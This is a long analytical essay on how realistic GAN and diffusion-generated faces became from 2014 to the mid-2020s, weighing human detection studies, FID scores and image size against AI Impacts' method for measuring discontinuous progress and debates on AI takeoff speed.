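Zhou and colleagues ran the HYPE test on five ImageNet classes at 128×128. They chose lemons, Samoyeds and libraries as easy subjects, and French horns and baseball players as hard ones. The table below includes SN-GAN, another GAN from 2018.

| Class | SN-GAN | BigGAN, untruncated | BigGAN, truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 12.0% | 20.2% | 18.4% |
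| Samoyed | 5.8% | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| Library | 13.6% | 22.9% | 17.4% |
| French horn | 3.6% | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| Baseball player | 2.8% | 2.2% | 1.9% |

Measured by human error rates, BigGAN did clearly better than SN-GAN on the three easy classes but no better on baseball players. Truncation made no reliable difference, though it did for StyleGAN's portraits.

The BigGAN paper gives two reasons why dogs are easier to generate than crowds. Dogs make up a large part of ImageNet, and people recognize them mostly by texture. The number of photographs can't be the whole explanation, because the five classes in the HYPE test average only about 1,300 photographs each, and lemons did about as well as Samoyeds. Lemons have a simple shape and a distinctive surface, while a French horn has coiled tubing that must connect properly and a baseball player has a body in motion.

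FID would have been a misleading measure of these differences. Untruncated BigGAN scored 76.7 on baseball players and 87.5 on lemons. Lower is better, so baseball players had the better score, even though viewers identified them as fake far more easily.

Zhou and colleagues also tested four GANs on CIFAR-10's thumbnails of animals and vehicles. The table shows the results alongside those for the same methods on CelebA faces.

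| Model | Error rate on CIFAR-10, 32×32 | Error rate on CelebA, 64×64 |
|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 13.2% | 3.8% |
| BEGAN | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| Progressive GAN | 14.8% | 40.3% |
| StyleGAN, truncated | 23.3% | 50.7% |

Progressive GAN beat WGAN-GP by 36.5 percentage points on faces but by only 1.6 points on CIFAR-10, a gap too small to show reliably which was better. StyleGAN was the first of the four to make a clear advance on objects, and some of that advance may have come from truncation, which the other models didn't use. WGAN-GP did worse on faces than on objects, perhaps because its mistakes were harder to see in the smaller object thumbnails.

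A version of StyleGAN2-ADA that is given each image's class later improved the best FID on CIFAR-10 from 5.59 to 2.42. Karras and colleagues concluded that CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images across ten classes, was in fact a small dataset. They did not repeat the human test, so it's unclear how much more often people would have mistaken the new images for real ones.

### What "narrow" meant by 2020

In practice, a narrow domain was a collection of pictures with a similar layout. StyleGAN2-ADA worked well on faces in paintings, tissue under a microscope and close-ups of dogs, although these subjects have little in common. Ordinary snapshots of cats were harder than any of these, even though they show only one kind of animal.

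Moving to a new narrow domain had come to require fairly few pictures. Branwen estimated that about 5,000 were enough to learn decent anime faces from scratch, and perhaps 500 to adapt his finished model to one character. The starting model didn't need to be trained on the same subject. Karras and colleagues found that a model trained on LSUN dogs was as good a starting point for FFHQ portraits as one trained on CelebA-HQ faces. For LSUN cats, only the dog model worked, apparently because the other starting datasets were not varied enough.

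GANs could not yet generate convincing crowds, people in action or objects with many connected parts. A class-conditional model could switch between subjects, but its user could not specify a combination such as a Samoyed next to a lemon.

More detailed instructions were hard to add even within a narrow domain. In March 2020, Arfa trained a StyleGAN that took tags such as "blue eyes" and "long hair" and drew an anime face to match. Branwen rated the quality as only OK. A few features such as hair color dominated, and many tags seemed to have no effect. He suspected that detailed tags made almost every training picture unique, which made the pictures easier for the discriminator to memorize. In a follow-up test on simple cartoon faces, StyleGAN did well without any description, but when it received a detailed one as a list of numbers, it left out whole groups of faces.

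## Was the improvement smooth?

GAN faces kept improving from 2014 to 2019, but unevenly, and 2017 stands out. Between March and October of that year, people's error rate in spotting 64×64 generated faces rose from 10.0% to 40.3%, and the leading models' full-size faces grew from 128×128 to 1024×1024 pixels. Whether this was a break in the trend depends on the scale used and on how the faces of 2014 would have scored, which nobody measured. The gains from Progressive GAN to StyleGAN2 look more even, at least when measured by FID.

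### Barnett's argument

In his 2019 essay on AI forecasting, Matthew Barnett used GAN faces as an example of fast but continuous progress. His subject was "takeoff", the period in which AI might go from limited abilities to very powerful ones. He called a takeoff continuous if it stays close to what people would predict from earlier progress and no single project suddenly produces an AI far more capable than all its predecessors.

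Other writers called the same idea a "slow" takeoff. Barnett disliked the word because continuous progress can be quick. His example was GAN-generated faces, which went from poor black-and-white images in 2014 to nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018. He argued that no project had pulled far ahead of the others, since each paper made minor improvements to earlier work and used more computing power. He expected GAN video to develop similarly, starting with simple, low-resolution clips, and would have considered high-definition GAN video in late 2019 unusual.

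Barnett's definition sets two tests, one for the trend and one for any single project's lead. He accepted that a large lead can build up gradually, so a lead counts against continuity only if it appears suddenly.

One commenter doubted that faces were good evidence for a quick but continuous takeoff. The commenter argued that generating faces had only become a goal in 2014, after which the number of GAN papers grew from a few a year to thousands and computing budgets jumped. On this view, many easy improvements were available because nobody had looked for them, and researchers could have made much better faces in 2014 if they had already spent some time on the problem. General intelligence is different, because AI researchers have pursued it for a long time.

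Barnett replied that he had offered faces as an example of progress that was both continuous and quick, not as evidence about how AI in general would develop. He accepted that there might have been a discontinuity in 2014, when faces first became a target, but thought the results in later papers had improved gradually and predictably.

The reply makes clear what he meant, but "gradually and predictably" is a factual claim about the faces, and neither he nor the commenter tested it with numbers.

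### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, from a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, sets out a way to do so. It expresses a jump as the number of years by which a new result is ahead of the earlier trend:

$$J = \frac{x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{last}}}{r} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{last}}), \qquad r = \frac{x_{\text{last}} - x_{\text{first}}}{t_{\text{last}} - t_{\text{first}}}$$

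Here x is the measure of progress, t is the date in years, and r is the average yearly progress before the new result. The formula converts the new progress into years at the old rate, then subtracts the years that actually passed.

In the group's example, a technology improves by 2 units a year and reaches 600. Five years later, a new version reaches 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the jump is 100 − 5 = 95 years.

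If progress is exponential, the same formula works with the logarithm of x. The group treats a trend as linear unless it curves upward, and leans toward exponential when the shape is unclear. It calls a jump worth more than ten years of progress "substantial" and one worth more than a hundred "large". A result counts only if there are at least two earlier points, since one point can't establish a trend. A researcher also judges whether the earlier trend was clear enough to call the jump "robust".

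AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends, from bridge spans to chess ratings. Twenty had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had one equal to more than a hundred years. The group chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these shares are probably higher than for technology in general.

The assumed shape of a trend can greatly change how far ahead of it an advance appears. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the SS Great Eastern, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any before it. The ship was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But a steeper curve, a hyperbola, fitted the warships' growth better, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

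### FID on FFHQ

For faces, the FID scores of Nvidia's three models on FFHQ are the easiest to compare, because the dataset, image size and research team stayed the same. Lower scores are better.

| Paper posted | Model | FID on FFHQ | Average fall per year since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Progressive GAN | 8.04 | |
| December 2018 | StyleGAN | 4.40 | 40% |
| December 2019 | StyleGAN2 | 2.84 | 35% |

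The first gap is 14 months, so its yearly ratio is (4.40/8.04)^(12/14), or about 0.60. The second gap is 12 months, so its yearly ratio is 2.84/4.40, or about 0.65.

Only StyleGAN2 has the two earlier data points that AI Impacts requires. In one year, it made about 0.85 years' worth of progress on an exponential scale, slightly behind the trend, and half a year's worth on a linear scale, so neither result suggests a jump.

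The starting figure, 8.04, is less reliable than the other two. FFHQ did not exist in October 2017, so Karras and colleagues later ran the Progressive GAN setup on it, with the old settings, for the StyleGAN paper. Better settings and longer training brought the older kind of generator down to 5.25. If 5.25 were the right figure for 2017, FID would have fallen by only 14% a year up to StyleGAN, and StyleGAN2 would have been 1.9 years ahead of the trend.

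That alternative overrates the older model, because some of the changes that produced the 5.25, including the R1 penalty, date from 2018. A well-tuned Progressive GAN from 2017 would probably have scored between 5.25 and 8.04. StyleGAN2 would then have been on the trend or up to about two years ahead of it.

The ten-year threshold is almost useless here, though, because StyleGAN2 would have needed an FID of about 0.015 to be ten years ahead of the 40% trend. In one test, real ImageNet photographs kept out of training scored 1.68 against the training photographs, so even a perfect generator might not get near 0.015. The FFHQ series can rule out a jump of a few years in 2019, but it could not have shown a ten-year jump. It also starts with Progressive GAN, so it doesn't cover the busiest period, between March and October 2017.

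### Human error on thumbnails

The HYPE tests do cover that period. Zhou and colleagues trained four models on CelebA faces at 64×64 pixels and showed the results to screened viewers. Since all the faces were the same size, higher resolution can't explain the differences in the viewers' error rates.

| Paper posted | Model | Human error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2017 | WGAN-GP | 3.8% | 3.2–5.7% |
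| March 2017 | BEGAN | 10.0% | 7.2–13.3% |
| October 2017 | Progressive GAN | 40.3% | 38.5–42.0% |
| December 2018 | StyleGAN, truncated | 50.7% | 48.2–53.1% |

The intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gaps. AI Impacts tracks the best result at each date, so BEGAN is the point of comparison for Progressive GAN.

Nobody ran this test on the GAN faces of 2014 or 2015, so there is no earlier data point. If we assume that the small black-and-white faces of June 2014 would have fooled nobody, the error rate rose from zero to 10.0% in the 33 months to March 2017, or about 3.6 points a year. At that pace, the next 30.3 points would have taken 8.3 years. They took seven months, which put progress 7.7 years ahead of the earlier pace.

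This is a remarkable acceleration, but it falls short of the ten-year threshold. That conclusion depends on an invented score for the 2014 faces, and a small change to the score would reverse it. The jump exceeds ten years if the 2014 score is above about 2.1%. At 5%, the earlier rate would have been only 1.8 points a year, and the jump would equal 16 years of progress at that rate.

A 2014 rate of 2% may be more realistic than zero, because viewers also mislabel some photographs. The lowest rate for any model in the HYPE tests was 1.9%, for BigGAN's truncated baseball players. The size of the jump also depends on BEGAN's score, which is uncertain. Even with a 2014 rate of zero, the jump could be anywhere from 5 to 12 years across BEGAN's confidence interval.

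#### Three scales for the same rates

The calculation also assumes that every percentage point is an equal step. On an exponential scale, going from 1% to 2% is as big a step as going from 20% to 40%. Another option is d′, the score that Lago and colleagues used for how well people separate fakes from photographs. If viewers make the same share of mistakes, e, on both kinds of face, the formula becomes:

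$$d' = 2\,z(1 - e)$$

An error rate of 10.0% gives a d′ of 2.56, and 40.3% gives 0.49, which is close to the 0 of pure guessing. The table shows the size of Progressive GAN's jump on each scale.

| Assumed error rate in June 2014 | Jump, percentage points | Jump, exponential scale | Jump, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.7 years | None | None |
| 1% | 8.7 years | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 2% | 9.8 years | 1.8 years | 3.1 years |
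| 5% | 16.1 years | 4.9 years | 7.3 years |

The jump disappears in two cells of the first row because any rise from exactly 0% is infinite on those scales, which makes the earlier progress infinitely fast. In the other rows, the answer ranges from about one year to 16 years.

The choice between the scales matters because people need only one obvious flaw to identify a fake, so steady improvement could produce a sudden rise in viewers' error rate. Suppose viewers have a 50% chance of noticing each flaw in a generated face. A face with six flaws would pass as real 1.6% of the time. Removing two flaws would raise that to 6.3%, and removing three more would raise it to 50%.

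The actual shares of generated faces that passed were 1.7% for WGAN-GP, 6.2% for BEGAN and 46.2% for Progressive GAN. These figures fit the example well, but nobody counted the flaws, so the fit shows only that such an explanation is possible. If that explanation is right, the technology improved more evenly than its ability to fool people, and that ability is what matters to anyone worried about fake profile pictures.

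Another problem is that the error rate has a ceiling, since a perfect generator would score 50%. If the rate started from zero in 2014, a score of 50% in October 2017 would have been 10.4 years ahead of the trend, so Progressive GAN could only have passed the ten-year mark by being almost perfect. The ceiling also explains why StyleGAN's further gain of 10.4 points over 14 months looks like a slowdown. There was little room left for improvement at this size, and truncation also helped StyleGAN.

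### Image size

Face size is a third series, and the only one with a data point for every year. The table lists the largest face a leading model had generated by the end of each year.

| Year | Model | Width in pixels | Doublings since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Original GAN | 48 | |
| 2015 | DCGAN | 64 (stated for its bedrooms) | 0.4 |
| 2016 | CoGAN | 128 | 1 |
| 2017 | Progressive GAN | 1024 | 3 |
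| 2018 | StyleGAN | 1024 | 0 |
| 2019 | StyleGAN2 | 1024 | 0 |

Three of the 4.4 doublings came in 2017, and none came later. The jump can be measured by comparing progress over the 16 months from CoGAN to Progressive GAN with the earlier trend, from June 2014 to June 2016.

| Scale | Earlier progress per year | Jump in October 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of width | 0.71 | 2.9 years |
| Width in pixels | 40 | 21 years |
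| Total number of pixels | 7,040 | 145 years |

The same image is either about three years early or more than a century early, depending on how the earlier trend is extended. The smaller figure fits AI Impacts' rules better because the earlier trend curves upward. Width grew by 16 pixels in the first 17 months and by 64 in the next seven. Researchers also usually change image size by doubling it, as in Progressive GAN's own training schedule. A jump of about three years is therefore the most reasonable estimate, though it rests on only two years of earlier data.

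Size is an unreliable guide to progress. In the trends AI Impacts studied, Grace found more than five jumps per trend for the sizes of objects, compared with about two per trend overall. Jumps were also more common in secondary features than in measures of how well a technology did its main job. A builder can make something much larger than before by sacrificing other qualities, as with the ship Great Eastern, which apparently never filled its cargo holds.

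Marchesi's GAN is a similar case. It reached 1024×1024 about five months before Nvidia's, but with no measure of quality. If his faces count, he made the jump in size, and it is slightly larger, at 3.3 years.

Generated faces jumped to megapixel size in 2017 with Progressive GAN, but it is doubtful that they were convincing. Volunteers in a study by Lago and colleagues recognized most of them as fake, though they couldn't tell StyleGAN's faces from photographs. Realism at that size therefore took at least another year.

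The jump was also partly due to the training photographs. Karras and colleagues noted that the usual public datasets had only small images, so no generator could learn megapixel detail from them. Once the team had made the higher-resolution CelebA-HQ, several years of improvements in training methods could produce a sudden increase in the size of generated faces.

Grace describes a similar effect in the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. Airplanes had been getting faster for years, but this did not affect the speed record for crossing the ocean, which ships held until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The 1919 flight roughly quadrupled the record.

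### Effort and computing power

The commenter objected to Barnett that a surge in effort explains the rapid progress, and the record partly supports this. Most of StyleGAN's improvement on FFHQ came from tuning, longer training and similar changes, including a return to a loss function from 2014, rather than from the model's new parts. These look like the easy improvements the commenter had in mind, available to anyone with enough time and hardware to look for them.

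Researchers would have needed high-quality photographs, DCGAN's design rules and the R1 penalty to make StyleGAN-quality faces in 2014, and all three came later. More effort might have produced them sooner, but nobody can test that.

StyleGAN2's final training run also used more computing power, with 2.25 times as many processor-days as Progressive GAN's had 26 months earlier, while FID fell by 65%. The extra computing can't easily explain all of that improvement, because in the test by Karras and colleagues, larger networks alone took the original StyleGAN only 27% of the way to StyleGAN2's score.

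Longer training can greatly affect people's judgments, however. Zhou and colleagues also tested StyleGAN at three points during a single training run. The human error rate was 29.5% after 4,000 epochs, 45.9% after 9,000 and 50.3% after 25,000. They don't state the dataset for this test, but the last figure is close to StyleGAN's result on CelebA thumbnails. The 4,000-epoch version fooled people less often than the finished Progressive GAN did, so a team that stopped training there might have concluded that the new design was a step backward.

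Counting only the final training runs also leaves out most of the work. The whole StyleGAN2 project used about 260 times as much computing as training its final face model. Comparable totals for the earlier projects would show whether researchers' effort grew faster than the quality of the faces, but the Progressive GAN and StyleGAN papers give only the computing used for training.

If rising effort drove much of the improvement, a smooth curve in calendar years depends on effort continuing to rise. It would be risky to extend the same curve to a field that had already had plenty of researchers and money for a decade. The commenter was right about this, and Barnett did not really disagree.

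### Few points and one team

The three series contain few independent results. FFHQ has three scores, the thumbnail test has four, and image size stopped changing in 2017. AI Impacts had the same problem with AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. The group found no jump of more than ten years' progress in AlexNet's error rate, but had only two years of earlier contests for comparison. Grace wrote that AlexNet was a few years ahead of a very short trend.

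She cautions that when a trend is short, noisy or sparse, many lines would fit it, so a new result that misses one of them is not very surprising. Most of the jumps AI Impacts found were departures from trends like these. Progressive GAN's jump in human error would certainly be among them, since its earlier trend consists of one measurement and one guess.

Sparse data can hide jumps as well as create false ones. With one score a year, a year of steady gains looks the same as 11 months without progress followed by a breakthrough. The StyleGAN2 paper reports intermediate scores for one such gap. The team added five changes one after another, and the last two supplied 96% of the improvement in FID. The order in the paper may differ from the order of discovery, but the results suggest that progress within the project was less even than the yearly scores.

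Nvidia's dominance also makes the pace of improvement harder to judge. Karras, Laine and Aila worked on all three papers behind the main advances from 2017 to 2019, so the papers' scores are easy to compare. But a single team can release a year of experiments as one large step or several small ones. The even pace on FFHQ may partly reflect the team's habit of finishing a paper each autumn.

Barnett's second test, whether any project suddenly pulled ahead, is harder to pass for the same reason. Thumbnails from Progressive GAN, released in October 2017, produced an error rate four times that of the best earlier model in the HYPE comparison. That is hard to reconcile with his statement that no project leaped ahead by a huge margin. The comparison included only four models, so it could have left out a strong competitor from that summer. But no other team had published a large and varied set of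 megapixel faces.

Nvidia's lead in image size didn't last long. Mescheder and colleagues matched it in 2018, using the CelebA-HQ photographs that Nvidia had released, although they gave no quality score. By sharing its code and data, Nvidia probably made the field's progress smoother than if it had kept its methods secret.

### Choosing the measure afterward

A more basic objection is that anyone looking back on a technology can find some measure that improved smoothly. In an exchange about AI takeoff, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about how much such trends can predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to become powerful abruptly, argued that some part of any process will look continuous, but its effects on the world can still be sudden. His example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which he thought added little to existing AI techniques yet broke the trend in how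 well programs played Go.

Paul Christiano expects more gradual change. He argued in an earlier essay that progress tends to be smoother on whatever people are trying to improve, while features nobody is working on can change rapidly. Yudkowsky replied that this explains the past but doesn't show how the technology will behave next time.

Both positions fit the face record to some extent. Nvidia's researchers aimed for a low FID and used that score to choose which training snapshot to report. FID fell at a fairly even rate. Human error on thumbnails, which they did not measure, leaped in 2017. This matches Christiano's account, but the two series cover different years. FID on FFHQ might also have shown a leap if someone had scored the models of early 2017.

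Yudkowsky's complaint applies to the FFHQ series in particular. Someone who wanted to show smooth progress could start in October 2017, use FID and report yearly falls of 40% and 35%. The complaint also applies to claims of discontinuity, since someone who wanted to show one could count total pixels and report a jump of 145 years.

The best protection against a biased choice of measure is to choose it for what it measures, before looking at the curve. Photorealism means that people can't tell generated images from photographs, so the human error rate is the most suitable measure, even though it has missing years and a ceiling. Assuming the faces of 2014 would have fooled nobody, the error rate on thumbnails rose a fifth of the way to chance in the first 33 months of GANs and another three fifths in the next seven months.

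## Were the faces of 2022's text-to-image models more realistic than StyleGAN2's?

The faces of 2022's models were probably not more realistic than StyleGAN2's. At 256×256 pixels, a leading diffusion model of 2021 had a worse FID on FFHQ than StyleGAN2, and in later experiments people usually found diffusion faces less convincing than StyleGAN2's. None of those experiments used faces from DALL-E 2 or Imagen, so the answer for 2022 is partly an inference. Realism improved a great deal for harder subjects, such as groups of people, which counts against the second part of the claim.

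### How a diffusion model draws from a description

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes each photograph with random noise, sometimes faint and sometimes overwhelming, and the network learns to predict the noise. Each pixel of the mixture has the value:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a}\,\varepsilon$$

Here x₀ is the pixel's original value, ε is the noise, and a sets how much of the photograph remains. If x₀ is 0.8, ε is −0.5 and a is 0.64, the noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.34. If a network correctly predicts that ε is −0.5, solving the equation for x₀ gives 0.8.

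To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise it predicts until a picture remains. Some models do this directly on pixels, while latent diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image (Ivory and Nightingale, *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, 2026).

Text steers every step. A separate network turns the description into numbers, which the diffusion model uses when it predicts the noise. Many models strengthen the effect by predicting the noise twice, with the description and without it, and exaggerating the difference:

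$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon_{\text{none}} + s\,(\varepsilon_{\text{text}} - \varepsilon_{\text{none}})$$

If the prediction for a pixel is 0.2 without the description and 0.3 with it, a strength s of 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5. A higher s makes the picture match the description more closely.

### FFHQ scores after StyleGAN2

Researchers kept using FFHQ after 2020, so scores on it show whether diffusion brought a jump in face quality. The table groups FIDs by image size, and only scores in the same column are comparable.

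| Model | Year | Type | FID at 64×64 | FID at 256×256 | FID at 1024×1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 2019 | GAN | | 3.78 | 2.70 |
| StyleGAN3, better version | 2021 | GAN | | 3.92 | |
| Latent diffusion | 2021 | Diffusion | | 4.98 | |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2022 | GAN | | 2.19 | 2.02 |
| EDM | 2022 | Diffusion | 2.39 | | |
| R3GAN | 2025 | GAN | | 2.75 | |
| D2O-F | 2025 | Diffusion, retrained with a discriminator | 0.85 | | |
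| Neon | 2025 | Diffusion | 1.12 | | |

The 256×256 scores come from *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025). The 1024×1024 scores come from *Scalable High-Resolution Pixel-Space Image Synthesis with Hourglass Diffusion Transformers* (2024), which gives StyleGAN2 an FID of 2.70, slightly better than the 2.84 in its original paper. The scores for the smallest images come from *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025) and *Neon* (2025).

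The large improvement of 2022 came from a GAN, StyleGAN-XL, which was posted in February and cut FID by 42% at 256×256 and 25% at 1024×1024 compared with StyleGAN2. Those gains took 26 months, so FID fell by about 22% and 13% a year, more slowly than the 35–40% a year between Progressive GAN and StyleGAN2. Latent diffusion, the method behind the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, scored worse than StyleGAN2.

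The comparison between latent diffusion and StyleGAN2 is less exact than it looks. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) reports new measurements of several published models, in which latent diffusion's FID rose from 4.98 to 8.11 and StyleGAN2-ADA's from 4.30 to 5.30. The researchers traced StyleGAN2-ADA's increase entirely to a different way of shrinking the photographs. The choice of shrinking method can therefore shift FID by almost as much as the original gap between latent diffusion and StyleGAN2, though the new figures put latent diffusion further behind.

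The same paper argues that standard scores are unfair to diffusion models, so FID alone can't settle which faces look better. FID may also overrate StyleGAN-XL, because its features come from an ImageNet classifier. *UCD* (2025) points out that StyleGAN-XL was trained using a network that had itself been trained on ImageNet, which may have leaked ImageNet features into the model. When the hourglass researchers measured the distance with DINOv2, a network trained without category labels, the 2022 model no longer showed an improvement. StyleGAN-XL scored 270 on FFHQ and StyleGAN2 scored 253, where lower is better.

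The hourglass diffusion model did not match StyleGAN-XL's FID at 1024×1024. It generated symmetrical faces well, while the only other diffusion model in the comparison produced noticeably lopsided ones. So even in 2024, diffusion models had no clear lead over GANs on large portraits.

Diffusion models improved a lot on small faces after 2022. At 64×64, EDM had an FID of 2.39, which Neon lowered to 1.12 and D2O-F to 0.85. But most of the faults people look for in a portrait don't show at that size, and StyleGAN's thumbnails had already passed as photographs in 2019.

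### The same viewers, both kinds of face

Human tests give a better comparison when the same people judge both kinds of face. In an experiment led by Alexis McGuire, 169 people labeled 96 faces as real or generated. The faces were FFHQ photographs, StyleGAN2 portraits from Nightingale and Farid's experiments, and portraits from Adobe Firefly, a text-to-image diffusion model. According to Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*, accuracy averaged 58.4%, and people rated the diffusion faces as less realistic than the GAN faces.

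McGuire's team concluded in *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy* that diffusion models make less photorealistic faces than GANs. But a second group of people trusted the diffusion faces most, rating them 4.70 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.36 for the GAN faces and 4.03 for the photographs. People can therefore trust a face more without finding it more photorealistic.

The comparison was fairly well matched. Each set had 400 faces at 1024×1024, evenly divided by gender and among four racial groups, and researchers had removed images with obvious faults. But StyleGAN2 had an advantage because it was trained on FFHQ, the source of the test's real photographs, while Firefly was trained on Adobe's stock and openly licensed images. Viewers could have recognized some Firefly faces as synthetic by their polished, stock-photo look, even if the anatomy was perfect.

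Differences in how average the faces were don't explain the result. Ivory and Nightingale located 478 points on each face and measured their distance from the average positions for real faces of the same gender and race. The GAN and diffusion faces were about equally average, and both were more average than the photographs. But within each type, viewers were no better or worse at labeling the more average faces. This is further evidence against the idea that StyleGAN2's portraits pass as real because they look average.

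In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) found a much wider gap. Their 184 participants viewed each 512×512-pixel face for up to 15 seconds. The GAN faces came from a StyleGAN2 tool and the diffusion faces from a single online service. Half the participants received training midway through, and the others took a break.

| Viewers | StyleGAN2 faces spotted | Diffusion faces spotted |
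|---|---|---|
| Both groups, first half | About 25% | About 90% |
| Untrained group, second half | 24% | 93% |
| Trained group, second half | 63% | 95% |

Each percentage in the table depends on only four images of each kind, so one unusually poor picture could change it a lot. The diffusion service may also have been worse than its competitors. Rehman and colleagues warned against applying the result to diffusion models in general. The gap is in the same direction as McGuire's, but it probably wouldn't be the same size with a wider choice of models.

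Two studies of newer text-to-image faces disagree. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* reports that viewers judged photographs real more often than diffusion faces, the reverse of the usual result with StyleGAN2. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, viewers recognized only 20% of the faces made with ChatGPT as synthetic and 62% of the photographs as real. Faces from text prompts can therefore fool people about as well as StyleGAN2's selected portraits, at least with a good recent model.

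Other results also show how much accuracy depends on the choice of images. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 people on 120 difficult cases, with generated pictures picked from the output of Midjourney, a text-to-image service. Participants were right 54% of the time. McGuire, Nightingale and Taylor (2025), in *AI Synthesised Faces*, reported 57.6% accuracy on a mixture of real, GAN and diffusion faces. Training in that experiment made people call more faces fake but did not help them tell real faces from generated ones.

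Even the type of screen can affect how accurately people detect generated faces. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), people using computers were 3.65 percentage points more accurate than people using phones. Small differences between separate studies are therefore poor evidence that one generator makes more realistic faces than another.

StyleGAN's faces have at least not become easy to spot. In June 2026, Amy Dawel, who studies face perception at the Australian National University, still described them as "some of the most convincing fakes available". PetaPixel's *You're Trying to Spot AI-Generated Faces Wrong* (2026) quotes her while describing a new training method that teaches people to look for unusual symmetry, proportion and attractiveness.

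### DALL-E 2 and its restrictions

The evidence from 2022 itself is mainly informal. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, which used a GAN, was written when DALL-E 2 and Imagen were new, and it described the faces from such models as "currently not as realistic" as StyleGAN's. The paper made this judgment in passing and did not test it on viewers.

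Swimmer963, an early user of DALL-E 2, gave a fuller account in *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do* after several days of experiments. The account lists realistic faces among the model's weaknesses, but DALL-E 2 could produce good faces when a person was the main subject. Faces in crowds often went wrong.

The user believed that OpenAI had deliberately limited DALL-E 2 to prevent fake pictures of celebrities. When asked for screenshots from the television series *Firefly*, the model reproduced the lighting and scenery but replaced the lead actor's face with another, the same one in all ten images. The terms of use also barred the user from sharing photorealistic faces, so the pictures online were not a fair sample of what the model could draw.

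Gwern Branwen went further in *Scaling Image Generation Will Work*, calling the problem with realistic faces "purely self-imposed". He expected DALL-E 2 to draw them well as soon as OpenAI allowed it. He noted that other organizations' models already drew realistic faces well.

These restrictions make DALL-E 2 a poor test of how well diffusion models could draw faces in 2022. They explain the altered actor better than the bad faces in crowds, since a limit on recognizable people would not necessarily distort strangers in the background. A face in a crowd has far fewer pixels than one in a portrait, and StyleGAN also had trouble with a second person at the edge of the frame.

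### What a sentence could produce

StyleGAN2 could make endless portraits, but its users could not ask for a particular scene, as DALL-E 2's users could by typing a description. When Swimmer963 typed a list of eight things, including a box, a ceiling fan and a rug, DALL-E 2 consistently drew at least seven of them and arranged them sensibly in a room, although the prompt had not mentioned a room.

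The new models could also combine subjects that rarely appear together. One example in the face-visualization paper is a raccoon detective in a trench coat under a New York streetlight. StyleGAN2 would have needed a training set of raccoon detectives, probably with thousands of pictures, to produce this. A text-to-image model can learn about raccoons, coats and streets from separate photographs and then combine them. Users could also mark part of a finished picture and describe what should replace it.

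DALL-E 2 still failed to draw many combinations of things. Swimmer963 spent half an hour trying to get it to draw two dogs dressed as Roman soldiers on a pirate ship, looking at New York through a spyglass. The model could draw the dogs or the ship, but not the whole scene. With two characters, it often gave one character's hair or clothes to the other. It also could not spell, except in a few cases such as "STOP" on a stop sign.

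Branwen blamed many of these failures on the way DALL-E 2 handled text. It used CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to convert a description into a fixed-length list of numbers. CLIP's training data rarely included two pictures that differed only in whether a red box was on a blue box or the other way around, so training did little to make it encode which box was on top. The part of DALL-E 2 that drew the image then had poor information about how to arrange the objects.

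Google's Imagen, announced soon afterward, relied less on CLIP and used a much larger text network. Branwen thought it was convincingly better at complicated descriptions and lettering, which he took as support for his diagnosis. He noted that by mid-2026 image generators could produce large amounts of accurate text.

### Portraits, whole bodies and groups

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, tested how realism depends on the scene. They made more than 3,000 pictures of people with Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion, and kept 450, chosen mostly for their realism. On a public website, they showed these mixed with 149 photographs. The main phase, from February to June 2024, collected about 540,000 answers from 37,568 people.

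| Scene | Generated images spotted | Photographs recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 72.7% | 71.1% |
| One person, full body | 77.2% | 75.5% |
| Posed group | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Candid group | 73.4% | 74.8% |

Kamali and colleagues concluded that people get better at spotting generated images as scenes become more complex. The averages only partly support this, because portraits were the hardest to spot but candid groups, which the team considered the most complex scenes, were almost as hard, within a percentage point.

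The difference is clearer among the tenth of images that fooled people most, which included about 16% of the portraits and 3% of the posed groups. The averages may also understate the effect of complexity, because the team left out 68 generated images that more than 90% of viewers had spotted as fake. The team found non-portraits especially hard to make without visible faults, so many of the excluded images were probably groups and full bodies.

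Viewers spotted 72% of generated images after one second and 82% after 20 seconds. The extra time helped most with objects that couldn't work properly, such as a tennis racket with loose strings. These faults are often away from the main subject, like the mismatched earrings in StyleGAN2's portraits.

The researchers also measured the effect of their own image selection. They took 39 of the prompts and generated at least 11 new images from each, without choosing among them. The original picture was harder to spot than 84% of the new ones. Selection mattered most for the best fakes. When people had spotted the original 30–50% of the time, they spotted the new versions an average of 31 percentage points more often. For originals spotted 70–80% of the time, the difference was only 8 points.

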